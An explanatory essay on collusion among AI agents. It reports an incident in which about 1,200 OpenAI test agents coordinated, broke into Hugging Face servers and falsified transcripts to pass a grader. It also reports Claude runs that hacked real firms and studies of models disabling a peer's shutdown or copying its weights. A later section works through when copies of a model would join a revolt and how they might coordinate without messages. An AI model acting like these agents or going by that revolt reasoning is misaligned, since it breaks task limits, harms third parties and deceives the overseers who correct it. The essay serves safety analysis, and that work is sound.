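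On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task left a short request for help where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

OpenAI has not published the exact number of agents it launched. If there were 20,000, about 6% used the board. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

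### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into the program. They could have passed by submitting these flags, but they had concluded from the published description of the test that an automated grader would also check the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), nothing the agents did afterwards improved their scores.

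To get past the check they expected, the agents tried to replace the programs with easier ones, falsify the records of their work, and interfere with the grader. They went into Hugging Face, which hosts data from AI tests, mainly to look for records that would show how the grading worked.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons 100 agents had for joining during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted information about the grader or access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of other runs. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents. The categories overlap, and the investigators did not have time to check the results closely.

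So the agents wanted a passing score, not power. But 66 of the 100 also wanted passwords or other access to computers. OpenAI also found that some agents had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were collecting anything that might help the group. Agents with a modest goal can still seek a lot of access if they don't know what will help them reach it.

On July 11, the agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. During the attack, they ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

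OpenAI did not stop the agents. Many of them, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day and announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own agents until July 20.

### How they divided the work

The agent that started the board was running out of computing budget, so it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. This successor sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed part of the work on. When Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random, nine had done work that could be traced to the successor. It also sent some assignments for the attack on Hugging Face, but other agents led the attack.

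The agents also developed rules. A shared file could have an "owner", "HOLD" asked others to wait, and "VETO" blocked a proposal. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some started adding cryptographic signatures, which let others check who had written a message. Nineteen agents signed 429 messages.

These rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Others overwrote one another's files or ignored requests to pause. Even so, Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran.

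### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some of this progress depended on experiments that could make the agent running them fail its task or crash. Agents recruiting volunteers looked for others that had little budget left or were "poisoned", meaning they had already seen their flag and expected the grader to disqualify them. One coordinator told a volunteer to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Another agent hesitated because it had a very large budget left. Others urged it on, and it eventually wrote that its prospects might be close to zero anyway and that a sacrifice was rational.

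In an early case, an agent agreed to try something that might restart its machine, then never reported back. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment.

Many of the volunteers expected to fail whatever they did, so they did not think they were giving up much. But agents also shared discoveries that could not help them, and the investigators did not notice any that benefited from the common work without contributing. Training may explain part of this cooperation. One researcher pointed out to the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain settings, which could be why they accepted assignments from strangers. Whatever the cause, threatening to shut down individual copies would not deter a group whose members are willing to end their own runs.

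### Why nobody raised the alarm

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another stopped because its instructions did not authorize an attack on Hugging Face. When a different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the agent that had stopped treated this as permission and carried on.

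A few agents did refuse. OpenAI quotes some that read the board, called the activity unethical and left. Others objected only to particular tactics. One agent proposed using a hijacked email account to ask a researcher for access to some data. Another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent complied. But Wijk and colleagues conclude that ethical doubts very rarely changed what the agents did.

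The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts, the full records of what each agent did and wrote, and found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none did. Some wrote that reporting was not their job or that they had no way to do it, and others posted their concerns on the message board instead.

If each of the 1,200 agents had had an independent 1% chance of alerting a human, the chance of them all staying silent, as they did, would have been about 1 in 170,000. The real chance for each agent was evidently much lower, and because nearly all of them ran on one model, they were likely to stay silent for the same reasons. Having many copies of a model is therefore a poor substitute for having a separate system monitor them.

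### The falsified records

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, showed an agent running one command when its computer had run another. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to have printed "SPOOFTEST". The investigators could not rule out more extensive falsification, because it would have been harder to find.

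The agents were trying to fool the automated grader and wrote very little about deceiving people. This is only partly reassuring, because people would have used the same records to find out what had happened. OpenAI reports that none of these attempts affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered output in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use different logs from those transcripts.

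### How reliable is the investigation?

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. Many of the transcripts were far too long for them to read, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These copies wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which contained errors that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. The copies also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one described how an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless label, without making clear that this was deceptive.

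GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

OpenAI set the dates and questions that the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also admit that some of their decisions about wording and redactions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They could not run the research model themselves, and just under a tenth of the activity on the board was missing from their data. They also did not examine what happened after July 13, including on July 19, when agents gained full administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers.

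The counts of messages and agents on the board are probably the most reliable findings, because they come mainly from simple text searches. The conclusions about motives depend much more on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgment.

### Was it a freak accident?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" but attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The scale of the attack does seem unusual, but it was not unusual for agents to improvise ways to communicate. They first used a message board on May 12, during training, when one agent needed a missing file. OpenAI later found that serious unauthorized communication, such as sharing data, had become more common over one of the research model's training runs. OpenAI wiped the board in early July, but agents had a new one within days. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*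 reports that OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organizations that its agents may have affected, and that some agents had used public wiki pages as message boards.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene but missed some warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One team saw agents using a message board in late May. In July, the leaders dealing with an outage caused by the agents did not realize how important the messages were, and testing resumed on July 7. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the cybersecurity advisory firm IANS, puts much of the blame on monitoring and governance.

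Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos took a similar view before the full reports came out. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he calls the incident "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and argues that familiar security measures still decide the outcome. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity workers, is also fairly calm. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, he compares AI to television and the internet, which also seemed dangerous when they were new, and says people can stay in control if they regulate who has access to AI and what those users do with it.

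Cotra is much more worried. Speaking for herself rather than METR, she said the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In a typical earlier case, one agent edited a test so that it would pass, whereas in this incident more than a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted individual agents. She thinks that another jump of this size could lead agents to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company, and that a takeover might start from there.

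"Halfway" is Cotra's impression of a trend, not a measurement. The agents showed that they could organize, specialize and persuade one another to break rules, all of which a takeover would probably require. They showed little sign of wanting lasting control or of trying to avoid human detection, and the attack faded when most of them stopped running. Cotra accepts that they were not trying hard to stay hidden, but thinks they easily could have if they had been trying to fool people instead of a grader, though nobody has tested this.

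Better security might well have prevented the attack, as McKerchar's argument implies, but that does not make the agents' behavior less worrying. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI concluded this in hindsight, however, and a future group of agents might be more careful about what it writes. Matt Chessen of the research organization RAND told CBS News that such groups' abilities already exceed people's ability to monitor them.

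### How personal assistants differ

OpenAI had switched off several safeguards for the test in order to measure the most its models could do. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, compares this to taking off a prisoner's handcuffs. In later experiments, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to break into computers during ExploitGym.

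A hundredfold reduction might have left the test with seven attackers instead of 700, or with none, since most of the 700 joined something that others had started. But ten million assistants would be hundreds of times as many agents as OpenAI launched, and if their work tempted them in the same way, some would probably still try to attack. Ordinary errands seldom offer such a temptation, though tasks that turn out to be impossible are fairly common.

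The test agents also had unusually good reasons to cooperate. They all faced the same kind of grader, so a trick one agent discovered could help hundreds of others. By contrast, an assistant looking for a house gains nothing when a stranger's assistant finishes a tax return. The test agents could also work for days, and OpenAI found that those allowed to reason longer were more likely to join the board.

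All 1,200 agents worked inside one company, on systems where they could communicate with each other. Personal assistants have different owners and usually run on separate machines. But most already have internet access, so they could leave messages for each other on a public website without breaking out of anything. Many also run on the same model, as nearly all the attackers did.

### Anthropic's agents acted alone

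After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organizations. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* reports that the incidents involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500 of those reviewed.

The Record reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, left the machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told the machines were offline. In the most serious incident, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack had the same name as a real one, and Claude attacked the real one. In another incident, the model recognized that it had reached a real system and stopped, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

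Claude therefore seems to have been mistaken about its target in at least one case, whereas many of OpenAI's agents wrote that they were exceeding their task and continued anyway. This comparison relies on what the models wrote, which doesn't always reflect why they acted.

Cooperation also greatly increased the scale. Each copy of Claude had to find its own way into a system, while hundreds of OpenAI's agents could use a method that one of them had posted. But copies can harm the same victim without communicating. Four of Claude's six runs affected the same organization.

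## Would assistants with different owners join forces?

Unlike the agents on OpenAI's message board, personal assistants work for people whose interests sometimes clash. A tenant's assistant might argue with her landlord's about a broken boiler, even though both assistants run on the same model. If that model had a hidden aim that both tenant and landlord would oppose, the two assistants might advance it better by helping each other than by serving their owners. But each would have to expect the other to cooperate and keep it secret.

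### When joining is worth the risk

Suppose that an assistant has an aim that a revolt against people would serve. It gains G if it joins and the revolt succeeds, and loses L if it joins and the revolt fails, perhaps because the provider then retrains the model. If it stays out, it gains and loses nothing. If p is the chance of success, joining is worth p × G − (1 − p) × L on average, which is more than zero only if:

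p > L / (G + L)

If G is 4 and L is 1, the assistant joins only if it puts the chance of success above 20%. If it has less to lose, with an L of 0.1, the threshold drops to about 2.4%. Many of the agents that gave up their own runs in the July 2026 attack were in roughly this position, since they expected to fail their tasks anyway.

An assistant with a lot to lose and little to gain is harder to recruit. If its gain G is 1 and its loss L is 4, it needs an 80% chance of success before it will join. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi proposes giving AI systems property for a similar reason. They would come to rely on the rules that protect what they own, and killing or robbing people would undermine those rules. Today's assistants own nothing, so the proposal offers no protection yet.

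The formula assumes that models calculate carefully, which real models may not do, and nobody knows the values of G and L for any real model. It is still useful because it explains why assistants might never start a revolt even if they all wanted one.

A revolt's chance of success depends on how many assistants join. Suppose, for simplicity, that it equals the share that join, and that each assistant joins only if it sees at least a 20% chance of success. If they all expect 10% of the others to join, nobody joins, but if they all expect 25%, everybody joins and the revolt succeeds. The assistants' aims are the same in both cases, and only their expectations of one another differ.

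In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much can depend on a single individual when people differ in how many others must act before they join in. Suppose there are a hundred assistants. The first will act whatever the others do, the second will act once one other has, the third once two have, and so on. The first sets off the second, those two set off the third, and soon all hundred have joined. But if the second assistant also waits for two others, the first acts alone and nobody follows, even though the average willingness to revolt is almost the same in both groups.

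### Copies that need no message

People who plan a revolt normally have to talk to one another, which is how many of them get caught. Copies of one model might not need to. A copy could reason that the others share its weights and will probably reach the same conclusion, so either nearly all of them are likely to join or nearly all to hold back. Each copy then has a reason to join if a joint revolt would succeed, and they all stay loyal if it would fail.

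Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one copy's decision doesn't cause the others to decide anything. Causal decision theory tells an agent to consider only what its own choice brings about. A copy that followed it would treat the turnout as already fixed, and would join only if it expected enough others to join anyway. Evidential decision theory lets an agent treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Suppose a copy is 90% sure that the others will do as it does, and that the revolt succeeds if they all join. The value of joining is then:

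0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 1 = 3.5

So the copy joins, even if it thought a revolt was very unlikely before deliberating. With these numbers, it only needs to be more than 20% sure, not 90%.

Copies of an assistant that work for different owners will have read different things. One may have a long correspondence about a boiler, and another a page of computer code. Neither can see what the other has read, so neither can be certain that they will reach the same conclusion. But a copy that reasons evidentially, treating its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose, could still join forces despite a good deal of doubt about this.

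The copies would also have to act at about the same time. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they had agreed on nothing beforehand, and most chose Grand Central Station at noon. Assistants might similarly use a widely reported public event as their cue to act. Developers can make this harder by running a model without a clock or access to the news, but that is hardly possible for an assistant that manages its owner's calendar.

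### Five hundred plotters and one informer

Large conspiracies among people tend to leak. Suppose 500 assistants are in a plot and each independently has a 1% chance of telling a person about it. The chance that they all stay silent is about 0.7%. If each has only a 0.1% chance of telling someone, the chance that they all stay silent rises to about 61%.

This protection may vanish if the plotters are copies of one model. The 1% could be the chance that the model is the kind that reports plots, which would leave a 99% chance that all 500 copies stay silent. Dividing the plot evenly among five unrelated models barely helps, because the chance of silence is still about 95%. Including one participant that reports half the plots it hears of helps much more, because that assistant is as likely to report the plot as a group of 69 independent plotters with a 1% chance each.

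None of the agents on OpenAI's message board alerted a person. Assistants with different owners would find this easier, because each has an owner who would want to know, and can usually tell them in a chat window that is already open. But the owner also has to take the warning seriously, and false alarms would make that less likely. If each of ten million assistants raised a false alarm only once in a thousand years, there would still be about 27 a day.

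A provider could also reward informers. If an assistant gets R for reporting a plot, joining has to be worth more than R, and the threshold rises to:

(L + R) / (G + L)

If G is 4 and L is 1, a reward R of 1 raises the chance of success the assistant needs from 20% to 40%. It is less clear what reward a company could offer a model, or why a disloyal model would believe the offer.

### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

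Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks AI safety researchers have been far too quick to assume that advanced AI systems would collude. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which restates an argument he has made for years, he describes how developers could make collusion a losing strategy even for selfish systems much more capable than people.

He imagines a group of AI systems that help people make large, difficult decisions. Several different systems propose plans, and others compete to find faults in them. People choose a plan, specialized agents carry it out in small steps, and other systems monitor the work. A deceptive plan would fail if even one critic exposed it.

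Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier, each with an opposite that makes it harder. His list was not written for consumer products, but it is a good way to judge them:

| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | Personal assistants in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few systems have to take part | Many have to take part | Depends on the plot |
| The plot can survive some refusals | One refusal ruins it | A refusal stops little unless the assistant also reports the plot |
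| The systems are alike | They differ in history and aims | A few models supply most assistants, though instructions differ |
| They can communicate freely | They have few, narrow channels | Most can use email or the web |
| They decide repeatedly and see one another's actions | They decide once and see little | Many keep memories, but they see little of what strangers' assistants do |
| They all know these facts about their situation | They lack shared knowledge | Much of it is public |

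Companies build consumer assistants to be well informed, connected and able to remember because owners want these features, but each one also makes collusion easier. Drexler's remedy is practical for a company that designs a set of systems to check one another, but nobody designs the whole population of assistants.

This does not refute Drexler, because he is disputing the claim that advanced systems would always collude, and one workable design in which they don't is enough to disprove it. He also argues that the safer arrangements are often attractive for reasons other than safety, since competing proposals and independent critics produce better answers. A firm that uses one company's model to check the work of another company's model is already following his advice on a small scale.

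His first condition needs qualifying. Adding systems makes collusion harder if all of them have to take part, as with the critics, but if a few hundred are enough, it gives a would-be plotter more candidates. Dictators who fear a coup keep their inner circle small for this reason. A plot among 500 assistants could succeed without the other ten million joining, as long as none of them finds out and reports it.

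### Would AI systems take sides against people?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a conflict would divide AI systems from people. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he points out that any group that believes it has a temporary majority of force could try to seize everyone else's property. For example, working adults could kill the retired and take their savings. He thinks they refrain mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, because such a revolt would be hard to organize, and because others might follow their example and revolt against them, rather than out of kindness.

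Hanson would expect AI systems to face the same deterrents. An AI that helped to dispossess people would have to wonder who would be next, perhaps older models or those with the least computing power. He also considers a milder revolt, in which AI systems take only their own freedom. He thinks people could afford to grant it, because AI systems would be so cheap to copy that their wages would stay close to the cost of running them. He considers it unwise to keep AI systems as slaves if they might plausibly resent it.

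In the forum discussion *Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk*, one of Hanson's critics notes that European powers fought each other constantly and still divided much of the world between them. Peoples who relied on the rivalry between Europeans for protection often lost their land anyway. The critic also asks what would happen after a first coalition. People might join most of the AI systems against a dangerous one, but somebody would have to be the next target, and people would have less to offer as allies as AI systems became more capable.

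The critic then imagines an Atlantis that European explorers reach in 1500. Cliffs protect it from invasion, so Europeans can come only as slaves, servants and hired craftsmen. Atlantean law forbids the inhabitants to learn how European technology works, which represents people's inability to keep up with AI. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber the Atlanteans a hundred to one and run the whole economy. Although the Atlanteans chose every step and each newcomer started out in service, the critic thinks the Atlanteans would have been foolish to expect to stay in charge.

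A skeptic in the discussion objects to an earlier comparison, that people are to AI as horses are to people, because horses did not build humans and humans did not start out serving particular horses. The Atlantis story addresses part of this objection, since its Europeans begin as servants, but they also arrive with shared languages, relatives and loyalties. An assistant that has only ever worked for a dentist in Ohio has no such ties to one that works for a bank in Seoul, unless their training has given them something similar.

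The colonial example does show that rivals can fight each other and still exclude a third party from the agreement they reach, so rivalry between owners is not enough to keep people safe. Hanson's deterrents depend on AI systems needing the same courts and contracts that protect people. If the systems found an easier way to settle disputes among themselves, they could keep the peace with one another and stop upholding human law.

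### How would they know whom to trust?

*Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, as saying that twenty superintelligent systems with different aims would naturally cooperate with each other but not with humanity, because people can't reason reliably about the systems' code. An AI that could predict what another would do might agree to cooperate on condition that the other did too, and neither would have to rely on a promise.

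Assistants with different owners are far from this situation. The landlord's assistant can't inspect the tenant's, and it may not even know which model the other runs on. It sees only messages, which a person could have written. A provider's security staff could pose as disloyal assistants to see which real assistants responded. If one contact in ten were a trap, an assistant that had to recruit 20 others would have about a 12% chance of avoiding every trap (0.9^20).

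Better tools for inspecting models could let one AI verify another's intentions, but they could also let a provider do so, and the provider would normally have much better access to the model. Progress that helped AI systems trust each other could therefore also make a plot easier to detect. This is a fairly strong objection to scenarios in which AI systems can verify each other's intentions but people can't.

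There are two ways around it. Very capable systems might understand the results of such a method better than people do. A copy may not need the method at all, since it can estimate what another copy would do by considering what it would do itself.

Trust can also grow from experience, without any inspection. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) describes a game in which an agent must decide how much of a limited budget to use on checking a teammate's work. The researchers tested six models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They set the teammate's track record and measured how much more or less each model checked than it did with a teammate it knew nothing about.

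The model that formed trust fastest and committed to its decisions earned the most in every scenario with setbacks. Another model never came to trust its teammate and lost in all of them. A penalty for indecision caused 99% of its eliminations, and misplaced trust caused hardly any. Owners who want their errands done will probably prefer assistants that trust others fairly readily.

The teammate in this game was a script, though, so no two models had to trust each other. The teammates also shared a legitimate goal, and it is much easier to rely on a partner to do its share of the work than to rely on it to keep a secret from its owner.

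### Conventions among copies

Assistants that wanted to revolt would need to settle on a common expectation, and experiments suggest that language models can do this without a leader. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had copies of a model play a naming game, typically in groups of 24 but sometimes in groups as large as 200. In each round, two members picked a name from the same list and scored points if their choices matched. Members remembered only their own recent rounds and were not told about a wider group.

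In each group, one name nevertheless came to dominate. Groups also developed preferences for particular names, sometimes ones that a single copy did not show when tested alone. Testing one assistant could therefore miss a tendency that appears only when many interact.

The researchers then added members that always used a different name. When there were enough of them, the other members switched to that name. The number needed varied greatly between models and between names.

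Each group consisted of copies of one model, and none of the copies had an owner to betray. The goal of the game was to match the others, so a copy lost nothing by going along with them, and L in the threshold model would be zero. A small minority that can change what a group calls something might have no effect on a group whose members risk being switched off.

### Models that protect other models

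More worrying results came in 2026, when Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at two University of California campuses tested whether a model would follow instructions that led to another AI's shutdown (Kahn 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). They gave seven models from American and Chinese companies work at a fictional firm called OpenBrain. The researchers did not instruct any model to protect the other AI, which they call its peer.

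In one task, the model graded 20 of the peer's answers, which were bad enough to fail, knowing that a low score would lead to the peer's shutdown. In a variant, the model could also edit the file that controlled the shutdown. In another task, the model was told to move files off a server that was about to close, but only those updated in 2025 or later. The peer's weights were in a file last updated in 2024, so a model that followed the instructions would leave them behind.

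All seven models protected the peer at significant rates. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of trials when the records described a good working relationship with the peer. Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights to another server in up to 97% of trials, and in one case it changed the file's date so that the file would qualify. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly, refusing the task and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. The models also protected peers they had worked badly with, though less often.

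Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism more often when it had a peer, in 31% of runs on average compared with 1% when it had none.

A replication makes it doubtful that this apparent solidarity among machines is real. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated the main tests on five of the models and mostly confirmed that they protect a peer more when the relationship is good. The rates were less stable. Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points, and Potter's team also got different results when it reran that model.

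The replication then replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose his job after a low score. Across four models, the employee received about as much protection as the AI had. With 50 runs per condition, the test could have missed a modest difference, but it should have detected a strong preference for fellow AI systems. The models seem to have been protecting a colleague, whether human or AI.

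An owner who relies on one assistant to check another should worry even if the motive is sympathy, because an inflated grade is just as misleading. The models also seem to have understood their instructions. In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning and gave a justification, according to the AI system that sorted the transcripts.

It is hard to predict whether more capable models will protect their peers less. Larger models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family generally protected peers less than smaller ones did. But longer reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective, while it made Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 less protective.

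These experiments covered models from several companies but tested them one at a time. The peer was a set of records and files, so it could not make an agreement or protect the model in return. The peer also worked for the same fictional firm as the model that protected it. A closer test of collusion between rival owners' assistants would have the tenant's assistant and the landlord's talk to each other. Both would have something to gain by betraying their owners, and there would be a real risk that one would expose the other.

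### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, let assistants with different owners interact in public. Soon after opening in January 2026, it claimed to have 1.5 million agents. Some appeared to found a religion, and others called for private channels that people could not read. Many observers took this as an early sign that assistants would organize by themselves.

The security company Wiz then found that the site had left a database exposed. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. An owner could register any number of agents with a simple program. The site had no reliable way to tell an agent from a person posing as one, and people had written or prompted much of the drama.

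Eighty-eight agents that agree with one another may therefore express the opinion of one person with a script. This also makes Moltbook a poor place for assistants to plan a revolt, because an assistant that read a call to rise up could not tell whether it came from a thousand other assistants, a teenager playing a prank, or a security researcher testing which assistants would answer.

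## Could obedient servants still harm humanity?

The owners could end up worse off even if no assistant ever answers such a call, and each one does what its owner wants, keeps no secrets from her and stops when she tells it to. Something that benefits each owner separately may harm them all when everybody does it. Their assistants might fight one another too hard, or push markets in the same direction. They might also do so much of the world's work that governments and companies no longer need people.

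### When both sides can afford to fight

Two sisters dispute an inheritance of $100,000. Each can have her assistant argue the case modestly, which costs $5,000 in all, or fight it with extra motions and expert reports, which costs $25,000. If both choose the same approach, each can expect half the money. If only one fights, she can expect 80%. After costs, one sister can expect to keep:

| | Her sister is modest | Her sister fights |
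|---|---|---|
| She is modest | $45,000 | $15,000 |
| She fights | $55,000 | $25,000 |

Each sister keeps $10,000 more by fighting, whatever the other does. So they both fight, and each ends up with $25,000 instead of $45,000, even though both assistants have served their owners well.

The sisters may be fighting only because their assistants are cheap. Fighting adds $30,000 to a sister's expected share, so it is worthwhile only if it adds less than that to her costs. If a law firm charged $40,000 for the same fight, neither sister would hire it, and both would keep $45,000. If fighting became almost free, the sisters would lose very little, but the court would still have to read everything they filed. Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that many institutions rely on this kind of friction. People could always have submitted hundreds of comments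 or applications, but it took too much time and money.

Helping one person can also harm someone who has no dispute with her. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulated an assistant that helps one user while a bystander shares the same space. In 27% to 96% of the randomly generated environments, depending on the conditions, the help left the bystander less able to reach the states he wanted, even though nothing in the assistant's goal was hostile to him. More capable assistants did not always do more damage, and how often the bystander was harmed varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even in the same layout. Developers could therefore reduce this harm by changing the objective, although the simulated grids were much simpler than real environments.

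A warning from an honest assistant would not stop the sisters, because each could understand the table perfectly and still do better by fighting. They need either an agreement that binds them both, which their assistants might help them negotiate, or a rule. For example, if the court charged $15,000 for the extra filings, fighting would cost $40,000 again. Neither sister would choose to fight, so neither would pay the charge. Putting a price on the harm works well here because a court has authority over both sides.

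No court has that kind of authority over rival governments. Hammond and colleagues note that groups of AI agents already recommend actions to commanders in battle. If responding faster gives an army an advantage, each government has a reason to let its systems act with less human review, even if all of them would prefer that none did. This is the version of the sisters' problem that could most plausibly threaten humanity. Treaties can help, but only if each side can check that the other is complying.

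### Prices that nobody agreed to raise

Owners benefit when their AI assistants avoid conflict with each other, but too little conflict can harm everyone else. For example, competing sellers keep prices down by undercutting one another. If their assistants learn that price cuts lead to price wars, the assistants may stop cutting prices, and customers then pay more. Economists call this tacit collusion when the sellers never discuss it.

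Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested whether language models do this. Four models each ran one firm in a simulated market for 200 rounds. In every round, each model saw all four firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, then set a price for a product that cost 1.00 to supply. The models' instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention coordination. The models could not communicate with each other.

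With ordinary competition, the price in this market would be about 1.33. A monopolist that owned all four firms would charge 2.05, and about 24% of potential customers would then buy nothing, compared with less than 2% at the competitive price. Lee measured how much of the monopolist's extra profit the four sellers captured. Four copies of Claude captured 79%, which gave each seller more than twice its competitive profit. Four copies of Gemini captured 72% and four of DeepSeek 24%. Four copies of GPT captured none, but their customers didn't benefit, because prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled.

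High prices are hard to sustain in this market. If three firms charge 2.05 and the fourth cuts its price to 1.50, the fourth firm's profit for that round rises from 0.20 to 0.34, while each of the others' profits falls to 0.08. The models that kept prices high had to pass up this gain round after round. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) also discusses an earlier experiment with GPT-4, in which the models' written plans often showed concern about price wars.

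Mixing different models did not reliably reduce collusion. Markets with two different models were on average about as collusive as markets with one. Two-model markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than the corresponding single-model markets. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Most of the models had learned or inferred something similar about how to make money, so the problem was not a defect in one model.

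These were each company's cheapest models, set to minimum reasoning, and real markets have new competitors and customers who bargain. How a firm sets up its assistant also matters a great deal. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Models that set a new price each round, using the full history of their rivals' prices, could keep prices high. Models that received summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing only occasionally moved toward the competitive price when they faced one another. A regulator who examined only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

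Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory, though it concerns older pricing software. Lee cites a study of German gas stations that found that, in places with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both adopted such software, but not when only one did.

The law handles this less well than the case of the sisters. Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, and these sellers never made one. Honest assistants would not solve the problem either, because the seller they warned would be the one profiting. Direct enforcement looks more promising. In another experiment Lee describes, telling the models not to collude made no reliable difference, but an outside mechanism that enforced the rule reduced collusion. However, overpriced goods are far from a threat to humanity, and a government that noticed them could step in.

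### When every assistant sells at once

Similar assistants can also destabilize a market by reacting to the same event in the same way. Suppose 1,000 people own shares in a fund, and every 100 who sell push the price down by another percentage point. Their assistants all follow the same sensible rule of selling if the fund falls 5%. If bad news lowers the price by 5%, all 1,000 sell, which lowers it by another 10 points, for a total fall of 15%.

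Now suppose that the owners' limits differ, with 50 people selling at each whole percentage from 1% to 20%. The same bad news makes 250 sell at first. Their sales lower the price enough to make others sell, but the fall stops at 9.5%. Identical limits do better after slightly milder news that lowers the price by 4%, because nobody sells and the price falls no further. With varied limits, it ends up 7.5% down. Identical assistants can therefore make a market look more stable than it is until a shock is large enough to make them all sell.

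On May 6, 2010, a program that did exactly what its owner had asked contributed to a crash in US share prices. A large investor used it to sell about $4.1 billion of stock futures at a pace based on the volume of recent trading, regardless of price. As other automated traders passed the contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster. Share prices fell by about 9% from the day's opening, with most of the drop occurring within minutes, before largely recovering.

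In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead many firms to take similar positions and behave alike in a crisis. It also considered whether a trading model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to make it more likely. The committee did not claim that AI traders were already doing either.

Markets have a fairly effective remedy because trades pass through exchanges that can stop them. After the 2010 flash crash, US exchanges began to pause trading in individual stocks that moved too far too quickly. No comparable mechanism can pause millions of AI assistants all trying to withdraw money from the same bank or buy the last fuel before a storm.

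### Is a group of safe agents a safe group?

Several researchers have recently concluded from cases like these that making each agent safe is not enough or, in Großmann's words, that alignment "does not compose". Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues argue in *Institutional AI* (2026) that agents that seem aligned individually can drift into collusion that an audit of any one agent would miss.

Whether this is true depends partly on what "safe" means. If a safe agent is one that faithfully serves its owner, then the sisters' dispute is a counterexample, and Lee's experiment comes close to a real one, because the models followed their instructions and customers paid higher prices. If a safe agent must also avoid harming strangers, then a model that helps keep prices high is not safe. Großmann warns against using "misaligned" for every bad outcome, because the claim that aligned systems do no harm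 would then be true by definition.

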